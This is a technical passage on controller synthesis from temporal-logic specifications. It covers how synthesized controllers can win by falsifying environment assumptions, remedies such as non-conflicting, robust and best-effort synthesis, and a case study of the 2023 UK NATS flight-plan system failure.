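Every assumption-preserving controller is also a best-effort controller, but the two definitions differ when safety requires the controller to stop the traffic. Suppose a specification assumes that aircraft keep landing and guarantees that nobody lands on a blocked runway. If a wreck permanently blocks the only runway, every controller that keeps the guarantee must end the landings, which is allowed for a best-effort controller but not for an assumption-preserving one. The idle controller in Example 3 fails both definitions,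 because a controller that grants requests achieves the guarantee and still lets the environment make new requests.

These definitions apply to a finished controller. The role-swapping test from the runway example applies to the specification before synthesis, and asks whether the environment can meet its assumptions whatever the controller does. If it can, every controller is assumption-preserving. Examples 1 and 3 both fail the test, but rewriting one assumption is enough to pass it. Replace GF r with

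G(¬w → F r)

which means that whenever no request is waiting, another will eventually come. The environment can now ask once, wait for the grant and ask again. If the grant never comes, w stays true and the environment owes nothing more. Both assumptions then hold while the guarantee fails, so the idle controller loses, even in Example 3. The repair works because it makes future demand conditional on service.

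Engineers who are designing both sides can also synthesize them together. If the program only looks for two components that satisfy the joint specification, each might work only with the other. In an example from Bloem and colleagues, one process must signal infinitely often but never twice in a row, and another must repeat each signal one step later. If the first process happens to signal every third step, a partner with a fixed three-step timetable satisfies the specification, but it fails when the first process is replaced by one that signals every second step. *Assume-guarantee synthesis*, by Chatterjee and Henzinger (2007), requires each process to satisfy its specification with any partner that satisfies its own. This would rule out the fixed timetable and allow a partner that reads each signal and copies it.

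### A robot that blocks the way

Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, build protection for the assumptions into the synthesis algorithm. Their main example is a maze with three columns and two rows. Walls separate the rows in the left and right columns, so the middle column is the only way between them. A robot must visit the upper left and lower right cells infinitely often. It shares the maze with a moving obstacle, and the two can never occupy the same cell.

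An obstacle that parked in the middle column could block the robot forever. The specification therefore assumes that the obstacle visits the lower left and upper right cells infinitely often. With this assumption, the robot can do its job by waiting for the obstacle to pass and then crossing.

Slugs, a tool for GR(1) synthesis, produced a different strategy. The robot waits until the obstacle has crossed to the upper row, then drives to the lower left cell and stays there forever. The obstacle can no longer visit that cell, which makes the assumption false, so the robot wins. If the obstacle doesn't set off at once, the robot parks in the middle column instead. The stricter reading of the implication doesn't prevent either manoeuvre, because the robot's goals are liveness guarantees.

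Majumdar and colleagues require the controller's strategy to be *non-conflicting*, meaning that after every finite play the strategy allows, the environment must still have some continuation that satisfies its liveness assumptions. This condition is weaker than the role-swapping test. The maze fails that test because some robots block the obstacle, but it has a non-conflicting controller.

No linear temporal logic formula can express this requirement, so engineers cannot simply add it to the guarantees. If an obstacle never reaches its goal, a single trace doesn't show whether it was unable to get there or could have but didn't, because that depends on which moves were available but not taken.

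The standard algorithm for GR(1) games computes the set of states from which the controller can win. It enlarges and shrinks sets of states repeatedly until they stop changing, at what mathematicians call a *fixed point*. With one goal for each player, a state gets into the winning set in one of three ways:

- It is one of the controller's goal states, and the controller can keep the play inside the winning set afterwards.
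- The controller can force the play closer to its goal.
- It lies outside the environment's goal, and the controller can keep the play outside that goal until it makes progress itself, or forever.

The last group includes both states where the controller is waiting for the environment to reach its goal and so clear the way, and states where the controller is permanently keeping the environment from that goal. Majumdar and colleagues' algorithm includes a state in this group only if some sequence of moves by the two players leads from it to the controller's goal. The controller then always chooses a move that brings it closer to its goal along such a path, so it can't stay put indefinitely, though the environment can lengthen the path.

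The players could keep returning to the controller's goals without passing through the environment's. Where the game allows this, the method also adds the missing environment goals to the controller's list. This leaves the implication unchanged, because the controller is required to reach its goals only when the environment reaches all of its own.

The extra condition adds a fourth nested loop to an algorithm that had three. With d nested loops, the running time grows as the number of states raised to the power d/2, rounded up, so the worst case is quadratic with either three or four. This holds for the symbolic version of the algorithm, which handles whole sets of states at once. The version that lists states one by one is slower in theory than its standard counterpart.

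Majumdar and colleagues ran both algorithms on larger mazes. They also tried a variant in which the obstacle can move two cells at a time and jump over the robot, so the robot cannot block it. The table gives the number of states in each controller and the time taken to compute it.

| Maze (columns × rows) | Standard | Non-conflicting | Standard, obstacle jumps | Non-conflicting, obstacle jumps |
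|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | 10, under 1 s | 46, under 1 s | 35, under 1 s | 50, under 1 s |
| 3 × 10 | 34, under 1 s | 1,401, 8 s | 1,119, 1 s | 1,513, 13 s |
| 3 × 20 | 64, 21 s | 5,799, 201 s | 3,926, 37 s | 6,000, 163 s |
| 25 × 2 | 94, under 1 s | 2,144, 4 s | 744, under 1 s | 2,318, 4 s |
| 63 × 2 | 397, under 1 s | 14,259, 32 s | 4,938, 2 s | 15,465, 54 s |

Whenever the robot could block the obstacle, the standard algorithm returned a controller that blocked it. These controllers are small because blocking is easy. In the 3 × 20 maze, the standard controller grows from 64 to 3,926 states when the robot can't block the obstacle and has to visit its goals.

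A non-conflicting controller leaves the environment some way to meet its assumptions, but the real environment may not be able to use it. In the maze, the robot follows the obstacle into the middle column and waits for it to continue to the upper right. If the obstacle first has to return to the lower left to recharge its battery, the robot blocks its path. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a "maximally flexible" environment, so an engineer who knows about the battery has to include it in the model.

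### Computing missing assumptions

When no controller can satisfy a specification, a program can look for an assumption that makes it realizable. Choosing a good assumption by hand is hard. Chatterjee and colleagues consider several candidates for a hardware specification with a cancel signal, which is similar to a specification for a runway that closes in fog and can never take two clearances in a row. Assuming that the fog never comes is too strong, as the runway example showed. Assuming that it lifts infinitely often still requires clear weather even when nobody wants to land.

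A weaker assumption is that whenever an aircraft requests clearance, the runway is clear at that step or a later one. This is too weak for a controller that must choose its output before it receives the weather input. The runway could be clear during two successive requests and foggy ever after. If the controller answers the first request at once, it cannot answer the second at the next step, and after that the fog prevents it. If it waits, the fog can set in before it has answered any request. Assuming clear weather at some step strictly after each request is enough. That assumption can be weakened further to let the fog stay once the aircraft has its clearance.

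An automatic search must also avoid assumptions that the controller can falsify. In another example from Chatterjee and colleagues, the controller must keep an output on until an input arrives. The obvious assumption, that the input eventually arrives, would make the specification realizable, but so would assuming that the output is eventually off or that it is eventually on. If the assumption is that the output is eventually on, the controller leaves it off forever, and the specification holds because the assumption is false. Such a repair would recreate the idle controller. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore accept only assumptions that are *realizable for the environment*, their term for assumptions that pass the role-swapping test.

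The method works on the game graph in two stages. The safety stage finds the states from which the players could still satisfy the specification if they cooperated. It then forbids every environment move that leaves this set, because no controller could succeed after such a move. This stage takes polynomial time.

The fairness stage deals with specifications that the environment can defeat by delay. It selects some of the remaining environment moves and assumes that the environment makes each one infinitely often if it has infinitely many chances to do so. "The fog lifts" might be such a move. Finding the smallest sufficient set of moves is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known. Chatterjee and colleagues prove the hardness by encoding 3SAT, a standard logic problem, as a game in which choosing the fair moves amounts to choosing truth values.

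They settle for a set from which no single move can be dropped. The program starts with every environment move in the set and goes through them one at a time, removing each move if the controller can still win without it. To test a set, it replaces the fair choices with random ones, because a move with a fixed positive probability and infinitely many chances occurs infinitely often with probability 1. A different order of removal can lead to a smaller set.

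### Why there is no single weakest assumption

An assumption should restrict the environment as little as possible, but there may be no single weakest assumption. Suppose an airport has one gate, which it must reserve either for flight A until A arrives or for flight B until B arrives, and it cannot switch. Assuming that A will arrive is enough for a controller to meet this requirement, because it can reserve the gate for A. Assuming that B will arrive is enough for the same reason. A single weakest assumption would have to allow everything that either of these allows, including traces in which only one flight arrives. The controller must commit at the first step without knowing which flight that will be, so it cannot guarantee the requirement under this assumption. The example translates a formula that Chatterjee and colleagues use to make the same point.

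Weakening an assumption about the environment can also restrict the controller. Suppose a runway controller must clear every aircraft one step after it requests clearance and must never issue clearances at two consecutive steps. The natural assumption is that requests never come at two consecutive steps. A weaker one is "requests never come at two consecutive steps, or at some point the controller issues an unrequested clearance". If the controller ever issued an unrequested clearance, this assumption would hold whatever the aircraft did, and the controller would have to handle consecutive requests, which is impossible. In effect, the weaker assumption forbids unrequested clearances. Chatterjee and colleagues observe that weakening assumptions as far as possible tends to leave only one permissible controller.

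Chatterjee and colleagues nevertheless claimed that the safety stage has a unique smallest answer. *Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis* (Brenguier, 2018) gives a counterexample. In runway terms, the controller offers the first aircraft the left or the right runway, and the specification requires the pilot to accept. Assuming that pilots never refuse the left runway is sufficient, because the controller can then offer it. Assuming that they never refuse the right runway is also sufficient, and neither assumption is smaller than the other. The algorithm of Chatterjee and colleagues makes both assumptions. Together they still make the specification realizable, but they are more than a controller at the start of the game needs.

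Brenguier also proves that a specification can have infinitely many assumptions that cannot be weakened further, even among those that the environment can ensure. These optimal assumptions correspond to *admissible* strategies, which no other strategy dominates. One strategy dominates another if it succeeds against every environment that the other succeeds against, and against at least one more. His method can generalize an assumption that an engineer finds natural. For a program that sends data over an unreliable network, the engineer might assume that the network never loses two packets in a row. A controller built on this assumption has no guarantees after two consecutive losses. The generalized assumption is that there is no point after which the network loses every packet, and the usual method of resending until an acknowledgement arrives works under it.

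### Permissive assumptions

In a system with several parts, an assumption about a neighbour becomes a requirement on that neighbour. If the assumption is too strong, it may exclude the only way the neighbour can do its own job. In *Computing Adequately Permissive Assumptions for Synthesis*, Anand, Mallik and colleagues (2023) therefore require an assumption to be *permissive*, in addition to the usual conditions that it be sufficient and realizable for the environment. An assumption is permissive if every trace that satisfies the guarantees also satisfies the assumption, so it never excludes a successful way of working together.

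They build such assumptions from a few patterns:

- The environment never makes a certain move.
- It makes a certain move only finitely often.
- If it gets infinitely many chances to make a move from a certain group, it makes some move from that group infinitely often.

The last pattern can also be made to apply only if certain states recur. Suppose an airport has two runways and needs only one open. Assumptions about single moves, as in the method of Chatterjee and colleagues, can require the fog to lift infinitely often from the left runway, from the right runway, or from both. Each of these assumptions excludes some traces in which the airport works. The group pattern requires only that the fog keeps lifting from one runway or the other.

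Permissive assumptions are also easier to compute than smallest ones. Computing one for a game with n vertices takes time at most proportional to n⁴, because the algorithm starts from a game in which the players cooperate, which is easier to solve. Anand and colleagues compared their tool, SImPA, with an older tool, GIST, on 230 games from a synthesis competition. SImPA finished them all, in 65 seconds on average. GIST exceeded the one-hour limit on 59 and found no sufficient assumption for another 20, since it uses only assumptions about single moves. The original GIST is no longer available, so Anand and colleagues used a version they wrote themselves.

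SImPA was also tried on an arbiter that shares a resource between two clients. The usual handwritten assumption is that a client never withdraws a request before the arbiter grants it. The computed assumption is looser. It requires that if one client keeps waiting while the other holds the resource, the holder eventually releases it while the first is still asking. If the resource were a runway, the handwritten assumption would rule out every aircraft that diverts while waiting to land, but the computed one would allow some diversions.

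Anand and colleagues leave synthesizing whole systems from such assumptions to later work. One obstacle is circular contracts like the one that let the tower and the approach unit both stop work. An assumption that is realizable for the environment helps, because the neighbour can promise to meet it unconditionally. It may still conflict with the neighbour's other duties, but a permissive assumption makes this less likely.

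### When the adversarial reading is right

Sometimes the environment is an opponent, and Bloem and colleagues accept that the designer may then want the idle controller. For example, the specification for a login system might assume that an attacker keeps guessing passwords. Locking the account after five attempts makes that assumption false, which is what the system is meant to do.

The plain implication is also safe when the controller has no influence on the assumptions. Brenguier proves that the environment can always ensure an assumption that concerns only inputs, provided that at least one trace satisfies it. Engineers can therefore quickly check whether trouble is possible, since it can arise only if an output appears in the assumptions or the controller can restrict the environment's moves. In Example 1, the grant appears in the no-repeat assumption, and in the maze, the robot's position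 limits where the obstacle can go. When neither condition holds, the standard algorithm has the advantage of speed. In the largest maze with a jumping obstacle, it took 2 seconds, compared with 54 for the non-conflicting algorithm.

Treating the environment as hostile also protects the guarantees against unforeseen behaviour, a protection that is lost when a controller is designed for one particular cooperative partner. Majumdar and colleagues still require their controller to meet its guarantees in every environment that satisfies the assumptions. Their only added restriction is that the controller must not make the assumptions impossible to satisfy.

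A single specification may need both treatments. The plain implication is adequate for an assumption about fog, because fog does not depend on clearances. But if pilots waiting for an answer do not ask again, requests depend on clearances, and an assumption about them needs one of the remedies, such as the conditional form in which another request is due only when none is waiting.

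## What a controller should do when more aircraft arrive than assumed

An environment can violate an assumption without the controller causing it. Bloem and colleagues imagine a flight control system that works correctly as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at the same time. With more planes, it may be impossible to meet every deadline, so the engineers wrote the limit into the assumptions. If a 101st plane arrives, the assumption is false, which makes the implication from assumptions to guarantees true whatever happens next. The synthesis program could therefore fill in this part of the strategy at random, and the resulting controller may serve no planes at all.

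The system could do better by turning away the 101st plane and serving the rest, or by serving all of them a little late. If its resources happen to be enough for these particular 101 planes, it could serve them with no loss of quality.

### Scoring the outcomes

Bloem and colleagues compare approaches to synthesis by scoring the four possible outcomes. Only the order of the scores within a column matters.

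| Outcome | Plain implication | Error-resilient | Cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions hold, guarantees hold | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Assumptions fail, guarantees hold | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Assumptions fail, guarantees fail | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Assumptions hold, guarantees fail | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Under the plain implication, a program that serves all 101 planes rates no better than one that serves none. Under error-resilient scoring, keeping the guarantees always scores higher than losing them. Cooperative scoring suits an environment made up of other parts of the same system, where a neighbour's failure also counts as a loss and the worst outcome is that both sides fail.

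Breaches of the assumptions and failures of the guarantees also vary in size. *Robust synthesis* requires that a small breach, such as one plane over the limit rather than 200, cause only a small failure, such as one late landing rather than a closed airport.

### Two requests at once

A small example from Bloem and colleagues shows the difference. A controller must answer requests r₀ and r₁ with grants g₀ and g₁ at the same step, but must never issue both grants together:

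G((r₀ → g₀) ∧ (r₁ → g₁) ∧ (¬g₀ ∨ ¬g₁))

The assumption is that the two requests never coincide, G(¬r₀ ∨ ¬r₁). Suppose they coincide once, at step 2.

| Step | Requests | Grants the plain implication allows | Grants under robust synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | r₀ | g₀ | g₀ |
| 2 | r₀ and r₁ | none | g₀ |
| 3 | r₁ | none | g₁ |
| 4 | r₀ | none | g₀ |

The plain implication and the stricter reading used in GR(1) synthesis both allow the controller to ignore every request from step 2 onwards. The stricter reading constrains the controller only until the environment breaks a safety assumption.

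Robust synthesis looks for the controller with the lowest worst-case ratio of steps at which guarantees fail to steps at which assumptions fail. The controller that shuts down has no finite ratio, since a single pair of simultaneous requests leads to endless failures. The controller in the last column fails once per pair. No controller can do better, because it must either leave one of the two requests unanswered or grant both.

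But the ratio doesn't distinguish between those two failures. If the shared resource is a runway, leaving a request unanswered makes an aircraft wait, while issuing both grants puts two aircraft on the runway. Counting broken guarantees instead of steps also produces a tie, since either choice breaks one. The engineer has to give the collision rule a much larger penalty or keep it outside the implication, as in the runway specification.

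Counting also fails for liveness properties, because there is no step at which "eventually" has failed. Some methods therefore assume that the liveness assumptions hold, and require that if breaches of the safety assumptions ever stop, failures of the safety guarantees stop too. Any breach could be the last, so the controller has to keep trying to recover. Tabuada and colleagues (2012), whose work Bloem and colleagues summarize, also require the effect of an occasional disturbance to fade over time. At an airport, this would mean that one overcrowded hour could not still be delaying flights days later.

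### Absorbing a breach without loss

Some breaches need not cost any guarantee. Bloem and colleagues describe three methods that make use of this:

- **Weakening the assumptions.** Topcu and colleagues (2012) weaken the safety assumptions of a GR(1) specification as far as possible, in much finer detail than a person would. For example, a flat limit of 100 planes might become a limit that depends on how many of them are already on final approach. The controller then keeps all its guarantees in every situation that the old assumptions excluded and the new ones allow.
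- **k-resilience.** Ehlers and Topcu (2014) build controllers that keep their guarantees through up to k breaches of the safety assumptions, provided that a long enough normal period follows for the system to recover. If tolerating breaches of one assumption means tolerating fewer of another, the method shows the engineer all the best compromises.
- **Recovery transitions.** Wong, Ehlers and Kress-Gazit (2014) start from a finished controller and add responses to inputs that the assumptions exclude. They add one wherever the controller could still meet all its guarantees once the environment returns to normal.

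A k-resilient controller prepares for breaches of its assumptions during normal operation. For instance, it might leave gaps in the landing sequence so that it can fit in an extra plane. Recovery transitions don't change normal operation, so they help only if the controller happens to be in a state it can recover from when the breach occurs.

All three methods enlarge the set of situations in which the guarantees hold. Outside that set, the specification again does not require the controller to serve any aircraft.

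### When the worst case is unlikely

In a second version of the airport example, the system could handle far more than 100 planes unless they all declare an emergency at once, which is possible but very unlikely. Ordinary synthesis considers only the worst case, so it treats the crowded airport as a lost position where all moves are equally good.

In the first version, the controller could still have enforced reasonable service, but nothing in its objective rewarded doing so. Here it cannot enforce its guarantees, though it would probably meet them if it acted to meet them. Robust synthesis does not fully solve this problem because it also optimizes for the worst case, so the resulting controller can perform worse than a more favorable environment would allow.

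When more aircraft arrive than assumed, a controller can follow a *best-effort strategy*. Consider the requirement GF(o ∧ X i), which says that, infinitely often, the controller offers a take-off slot (o) and a pilot uses it at the next step (i). No controller can force pilots to take off, but one that offers slots as often as possible may succeed, while one that never offers any is certain to fail. Bloem and colleagues report that Faella (2009) recommends admissible strategies, which are those that no other strategy dominates. For a large class of goals, a program can compute an admissible strategy by combining a winning strategy, used wherever one exists, with a strategy for all other positions that succeeds if the environment cooperates. The controller therefore keeps its guarantee of success wherever one is possible.

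If engineers know how likely the bad cases are, they can instead maximize the probability of success. The resulting controller may fail in a hostile environment where a more cautious one would have succeeded. Probabilities can also help engineers decide in advance how far to relax a requirement. *Formal Specification and Analysis of Autonomous Systems under Partial Compliance* (Morse, Araiza-Illan and colleagues, 2016) studies a household robot that serves a person with memory loss. It combines six speed limits with ten time limits to get 60 specifications, ordered from strict to loose. A probabilistic model checker then computes the robot's chance of completing its task under each, and the designer can pick the strictest specifications that reach an acceptable chance. An airport could use the same method to weigh longer delays against the chance of serving every plane.

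The controller can also call a human. In a method by Li and colleagues (2014), a program first computes a *counterstrategy*, a plan by which the environment could defeat the controller. During operation, the controller compares the environment's behaviour with this plan and, if they match, alerts the operator a set number of steps before a possible failure. Calling a human works only if the operator can do something the controller cannot. A person who takes over 101 planes has the same runways as the controller and less time to understand the situation.

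Bloem and colleagues want a controller that is correct, keeps working after an assumption is violated, keeps trying when it cannot guarantee success, and does not prevent the environment from meeting its assumptions. They conclude that no existing approach does all of this.

### Which breaches a monitor can detect

A fallback that starts when an assumption fails needs a *run-time monitor*, a program that checks the assumptions against what happens. The form of an assumption determines how soon the monitor can report a breach.

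| Assumption | When a monitor can report a breach |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 planes arrive at once | As soon as the 100th arrives |
| At least k requests come in every T minutes | At the end of the first T minutes with fewer than k |
| Requests come infinitely often | Never |

Because the unbounded floor is a liveness property, a monitor for it would stay quiet even if all traffic had stopped for good.

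An engineer can work around this by having the monitor check a bounded version of the assumption, such as "a request arrives within three hours", and leaving the unbounded version in the specification. If three hours pass without a request, the monitor raises an alarm, but the controller must still do everything the specification requires.

### Rewriting the specification after a breach

Once a monitor has recorded a breach, engineers can revise the specification and build a new controller. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel automate the revision in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (preprint, September 2026). Their program takes a specification and a finite trace that breaks its assumptions. It then searches for a realizable specification whose weaker assumptions allow the trace and whose guarantees are as strong as possible.

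One of their examples resembles the runway that closes in fog. An arbiter shares a data bus between two devices and must not grant access while the bus is locked. The original specification assumes that the bus is never locked, but it is later locked. An earlier method by Buckworth and colleagues (2023) repaired the specification by dropping both this assumption and the rule against granting access to a locked bus. On the runway, that would mean clearing aircraft into fog. The better repair assumes that the bus is unlocked infinitely often, which preserves every guarantee.

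The program works as follows:

1. It finds the assumptions that the trace breaks and generates weaker versions that allow the trace. It can narrow the condition under which a rule applies, add an alternative to what the rule requires, or replace an immediate requirement with an eventual one.
2. It checks which of the resulting specifications are realizable with the original guarantees. If there are any, it combines the best of them and stops.
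3. Otherwise, it computes counterstrategies and extracts short plays in which the environment makes a guarantee fail.
4. It weakens the guarantees until they allow those plays, checks again, and repeats steps 3 and 4 until it has realizable specifications. The search always ends, because a finite set of variables permits only finitely many different weakenings.

Georgescu and colleagues use five small case studies to compare this with a simpler program, which deletes the broken assumptions and then deletes as few guarantees as possible.

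| Case study | Variables | Specifications explored | Effect of deletion on the guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 7 | 21 | None lost |
| Traffic lights, two roads | 5 | 21 | None lost |
| Traffic light, one road | 4 | 12 | One lost |
| Bus arbiter | 5 | 831 | One lost |
| Mine pump | 3 | 4,571 | One of two lost |

They report that the learned specification is better than every specification produced by deletion in all five cases, and always keeps all the original guarantees.

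The mine pump is a less clear success than this suggests. The pump must run when the water is high and stop when there is methane, which could explode. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together, but in the trace they do. Deletion leaves a choice between a pump that never stops and one that never starts. The learned specification looks better, but the version printed in the appendix has a weaker methane rule, which requires the pump to be off one step after methane appears unless water and methane are both high at that later step.

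The printed version also lets the controller break its own assumption. The new assumption is that water and methane are never both high while the pump is on. At each step the controller reads the sensors before it sets the pump, so when both readings are high, it can break the assumption by turning the pump on.

- If the controller leaves the pump off, the water rule requires it to be on at the next step. Should the methane clear by then, the methane rule requires it to be off, and the controller fails.
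- If the controller switches the pump on at once, the assumption becomes false and the controller has no further obligations.

The only way to satisfy the specification is therefore to start the pump in methane. Its guarantees hold only as long as water and methane never coincide, as the original specification assumed. A check for controllers that falsify their assumptions could reveal this problem, which comparing the strength of formulas doesn't.

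Georgescu and colleagues also depart from the usual advice to make assumptions as weak as possible. Between two repairs with the same guarantees, they prefer the one with stronger assumptions. They argue that a single trace gives little evidence of what else the environment may do, and that allowing for much more than the trace shows can be a mistake. In one of their examples, the assumption G a has failed, where a and b are inputs. Weakening it to either G(a ∨ b) or GF a preserves all the guarantees, but weakening it further to GF(a ∨ b), which both imply, makes the specification unrealizable.

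This caution makes another repair more likely, since stronger assumptions are easier to break. Georgescu and colleagues say the search is too slow to run during operation, so engineers would have to predict failures and prepare repairs in advance. The search for the mine pump, which has only three variables, required more than 4,500 candidates. At a crowded airport, planes could run out of fuel before a repair is found, so it is more useful to build tolerance into the original controller.

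### The cost of adding fallbacks

Every fallback gives engineers more to write and check. Bloem and colleagues raise this problem when discussing how to prevent unnecessary grants. An engineer could list every situation in which the controller should not issue a grant, but in a large system this is tedious and error-prone. A specification should describe what a system does and leave open how it does it. If it has to prescribe the behaviour in every situation, the engineer might as well write the controller directly. Morse and colleagues similarly complain that formal languages make designers enumerate a system's behaviours and contexts, which takes deep knowledge and a lot of modelling.

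The engineer can assign a penalty to each unnecessary grant, rather than list the forbidden ones, and let the program find the controller with the lowest penalty. Choosing the penalties is also difficult, and Bloem and colleagues doubt that a single number can capture how desirable a system is. The methods for k-resilience, recovery transitions and best-effort strategies go further by deriving the fallbacks from the existing specification. The engineer writes less but still has to judge whether the derived behaviour is acceptable.

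The automatic tests in *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (Ehlers and Raman, 2014) can help with that, and they produce a report. One test identifies superfluous assumptions by removing each in turn and checking whether the specification stays realizable. Another finds positions from which the controller can make an assumption fail. It adds GF false, a guarantee that nothing can satisfy, so the controller can win only by breaking an assumption.

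A third test counts how many breaches of an assumption a controller can tolerate, and in one example it showed that a controller could refuse service. A delivery robot must visit a target area whenever it receives a signal, without hitting an obstacle one cell away. The signal may come only after the robot has declared itself ready. Ehlers and Raman expected the robot to tolerate one wrong movement, but the test showed that it could tolerate five. The specification never required the robot to declare itself ready, so it could avoid every delivery and stay well away from the obstacle. When they required it to declare itself ready infinitely often, it could tolerate only one wrong movement.

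## Air traffic cut for safety in the UK in 2023 and the United States in 2025

On 28 August 2023, a public holiday, a single flight plan caused the system that processes flight plans for UK airspace to shut down, and airlines cancelled more than 1,500 flights that day. In November 2025, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to cut flights at 40 large airports because too few air traffic controllers were at work. Both cases were refusals of service for the sake of safety, caused by a drop in the capacity to handle traffic. Traffic was not unexpectedly heavy in either country, unlike in the example of the airport where a 101st plane arrives.

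### Two places called DVL

NATS controls en-route air traffic over the UK. Airlines describe a planned route as a list of waypoints, which are named points on the map. On 28 August an airline filed a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. Eurocontrol, which distributes flight plans in Europe, accepted it and added waypoints along the route. The message that NATS received at 08:32 contained both the original plan and the longer list.

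A program called FPRSA-R then had to extract the UK part of the route for the controllers. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) reconstructs what it did:

1. It found the point where the flight would enter UK airspace, APSOV.
2. It looked for the exit point. The best candidate was SITET, but Eurocontrol had added that waypoint and it was not in the original plan, so the program correctly rejected it.
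3. It rejected the next candidate, ETRAT, for the same reason.
4. It tried DVL, the code for Deauville in France. The original plan did contain "DVL", so the program accepted it.
5. In the original plan, however, DVL meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The flight now appeared to leave UK airspace long before entering it.

The program relied on the assumption that a name in both lists refers to the same place, but nothing in the environment guaranteed this. More than 3,000 waypoints around the world share a code with another, and current standards require only that such waypoints be far apart. The two in this case were about 4,000 nautical miles apart (NATS, 2023, preliminary report), and the airline's plan complied with all the rules.

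NATS's design guide for the program described how to handle duplicate names, but the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, missed that step when writing the code. The assumption that names were unique was therefore in the code, not the specification.

In its final report, NATS lists six conditions that had to coincide to cause the failure, and argues that nobody can test every combination. The program had already processed more than 15 million plans, but none had produced this combination, so they were vacuous as tests for this fault, like most of the simulated gearbox runs. The Civil Aviation Authority's panel expected the manufacturer and NATS to have tested the duplicate-name rule, since NATS had specified it. The panel's argument is stronger, because testing a rule that is already written down doesn't require testing every combination of inputs.

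### Why both systems shut down

When FPRSA-R found an exit before the entry, it raised a critical exception, disconnected itself and went into maintenance mode, a fail-safe state designed to keep corrupt flight data from reaching a controller. The backup then took over, received the same plan and shut down in the same way. The whole sequence took less than 20 seconds.

The backup had its own hardware, power supply and data feed, and stood in a separate room, which protected against equipment failure. It ran the same software as the main system, so it gave no protection against a programming error. NATS told the panel that it uses different software in the main and backup systems only where safety is most critical, such as radar and radio, because developing and checking a second version is expensive. Neither NATS nor the manufacturer knew of any air traffic service that did this for flight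 plans.

A better design might have set the faulty plan aside and continued with the others. NATS and the manufacturer gave several reasons for not doing this:

- The system must not lose any message, because later messages amend earlier ones.
- The software could not tell whether one plan was faulty or many.
- The error occurred before the checks that would have removed the plan from the queue and sent it to a person.

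The panel was not persuaded, and a later test supported it by showing that shutting down was not the only safe response. In June 2024, NATS tested the original 2018 version of the program and found that it would have sent the plan to staff for manual processing and continued with the rest. The Civil Aviation Authority reports in an addendum that this version contained a separate check for nonsensical results, which NATS had not known about. The program changed substantially in 2021, and the software in use in 2023 no longer had the check.

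Restarting the program did not help either. The system that delivers messages to FPRSA-R keeps each one at the front of its queue until FPRSA-R acknowledges it. FPRSA-R shut down before it could acknowledge the faulty plan, so every time engineers reconnected the two systems, it received the same plan and shut down again. Resending a message until it is acknowledged works only if the message doesn't disable the receiver.

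Engineers had created a separate queue to hold back new messages and believed that nothing was reaching FPRSA-R, so they ruled out a single bad flight plan and looked for more complicated faults. The specialist on call was at home and took an hour and a half to arrive. NATS contacted the manufacturer only after four hours, and its engineers worked out in about 20 minutes how to isolate the message. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27.

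### From 800 plans an hour to 60

FPRSA-R processes about 800 flight plans an hour on a busy day, while staff entering them by hand could manage about 60. The staff had seven terminals, but all the data came from a single printer, in a format they had to translate as they typed.

The controllers' system also held enough flight data from before the failure to last four hours. Airlines constantly change routes, heights and departure times, and staff could not enter all the changes, so NATS limited traffic well before the four hours were up. The table gives the number of flights allowed per hour in the areas controlled from NATS's two centres, Swanwick and Prestwick.

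| From | Swanwick | Prestwick | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:00 | 300 | 60 | 360 |
| 12:30 | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| 13:00 | 20 | 10 | 30 |

According to NATS, the first limit was about three quarters of expected demand, which makes the last one about 6%. Actual traffic was heavier because the limits applied only to departures from Europe and neighbouring regions. NATS still had to accept long-haul flights from elsewhere and all flights already in the air. Staff also exempted 365 flights that they judged they could handle safely.

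NATS refused service only to aircraft on the ground, which could safely wait. Staff entering data by hand gave priority to flights already airborne. NATS later examined radar records and safety reports and found no flight safety events caused by the failure.

In its preliminary report, NATS said that about 5,500 flights operated on the day and that the failure delayed around 575 of them. The Civil Aviation Authority estimates that the failure affected more than 700,000 passengers. About 300,000 had their flights cancelled, 95,000 were delayed by more than three hours, and at least another 300,000 had shorter delays. The Authority estimates the total cost at £75 million to £100 million, of which airlines paid about £65 million.

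### Harm on the ground

NATS acknowledges in its final report that reducing the risk to aircraft in the air moves risk to the ground, including to passengers stuck in terminals. Its incident procedures did not weigh this risk because NATS does not control what happens on the ground.

The Civil Aviation Authority's review documents some results that a count of flight safety events does not include. Heathrow was so crowded, inside and on the roads around it, that people worried about safety. Some passengers had packed their medication in suitcases they could no longer reach. A disabled passenger trying to return from Portugal could not get the wheelchair she had booked, spent two days waiting, and had still not fully recovered months later.

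Refusing flights also reduced demand, as in the specifications where a withheld grant stops further requests. Airlines did not know when the limits would end, so they cancelled flights for the rest of the day. NATS lifted the last restriction at 18:03, but by 20:30 Gatwick expected only four arrivals an hour, compared with a normal 20, and controllers had spare capacity.

### Capacity as a limit and delay as a cost

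The limits on 28 August are an extreme use of *air traffic flow and capacity management*, which keeps the number of flights in each part of the airspace within what its controllers can handle. Beiser, Hecher and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Air Traffic Flow and Capacity Management via Answer Set Programming*, state the problem formally. They divide the airspace into sectors and require

q(i, t) ≤ cap(i, t)

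for every sector i and time t, where q is the number of flights in the sector and cap is its capacity. A program can meet this limit by holding flights on the ground, rerouting them or redrawing the sectors. Among the plans that meet it, the best has the lowest total arrival delay. Other costs, such as the number of sectors in use and the number of flights changed, only break ties.

In the running example, two light aircraft fly in opposite directions between two airports, and both plan to cross a sector that can hold only one aircraft at a time. Time is divided into 15-minute steps. One flight is in the sector at steps 3 to 5 and the other at steps 4 to 7, so they overlap at steps 4 and 5. Holding the later flight on the ground for two steps would remove the overlap but make it 30 minutes late. Rerouting it through a different sector, on a route of the same length, would do so without any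 delay, so the program selects that option.

This formulation treats safety and service differently from FPRSA-R's specification. No sector may exceed its capacity, however much delay that would save. But every flight must also reach its destination, so the program can delay flights but not cancel them.

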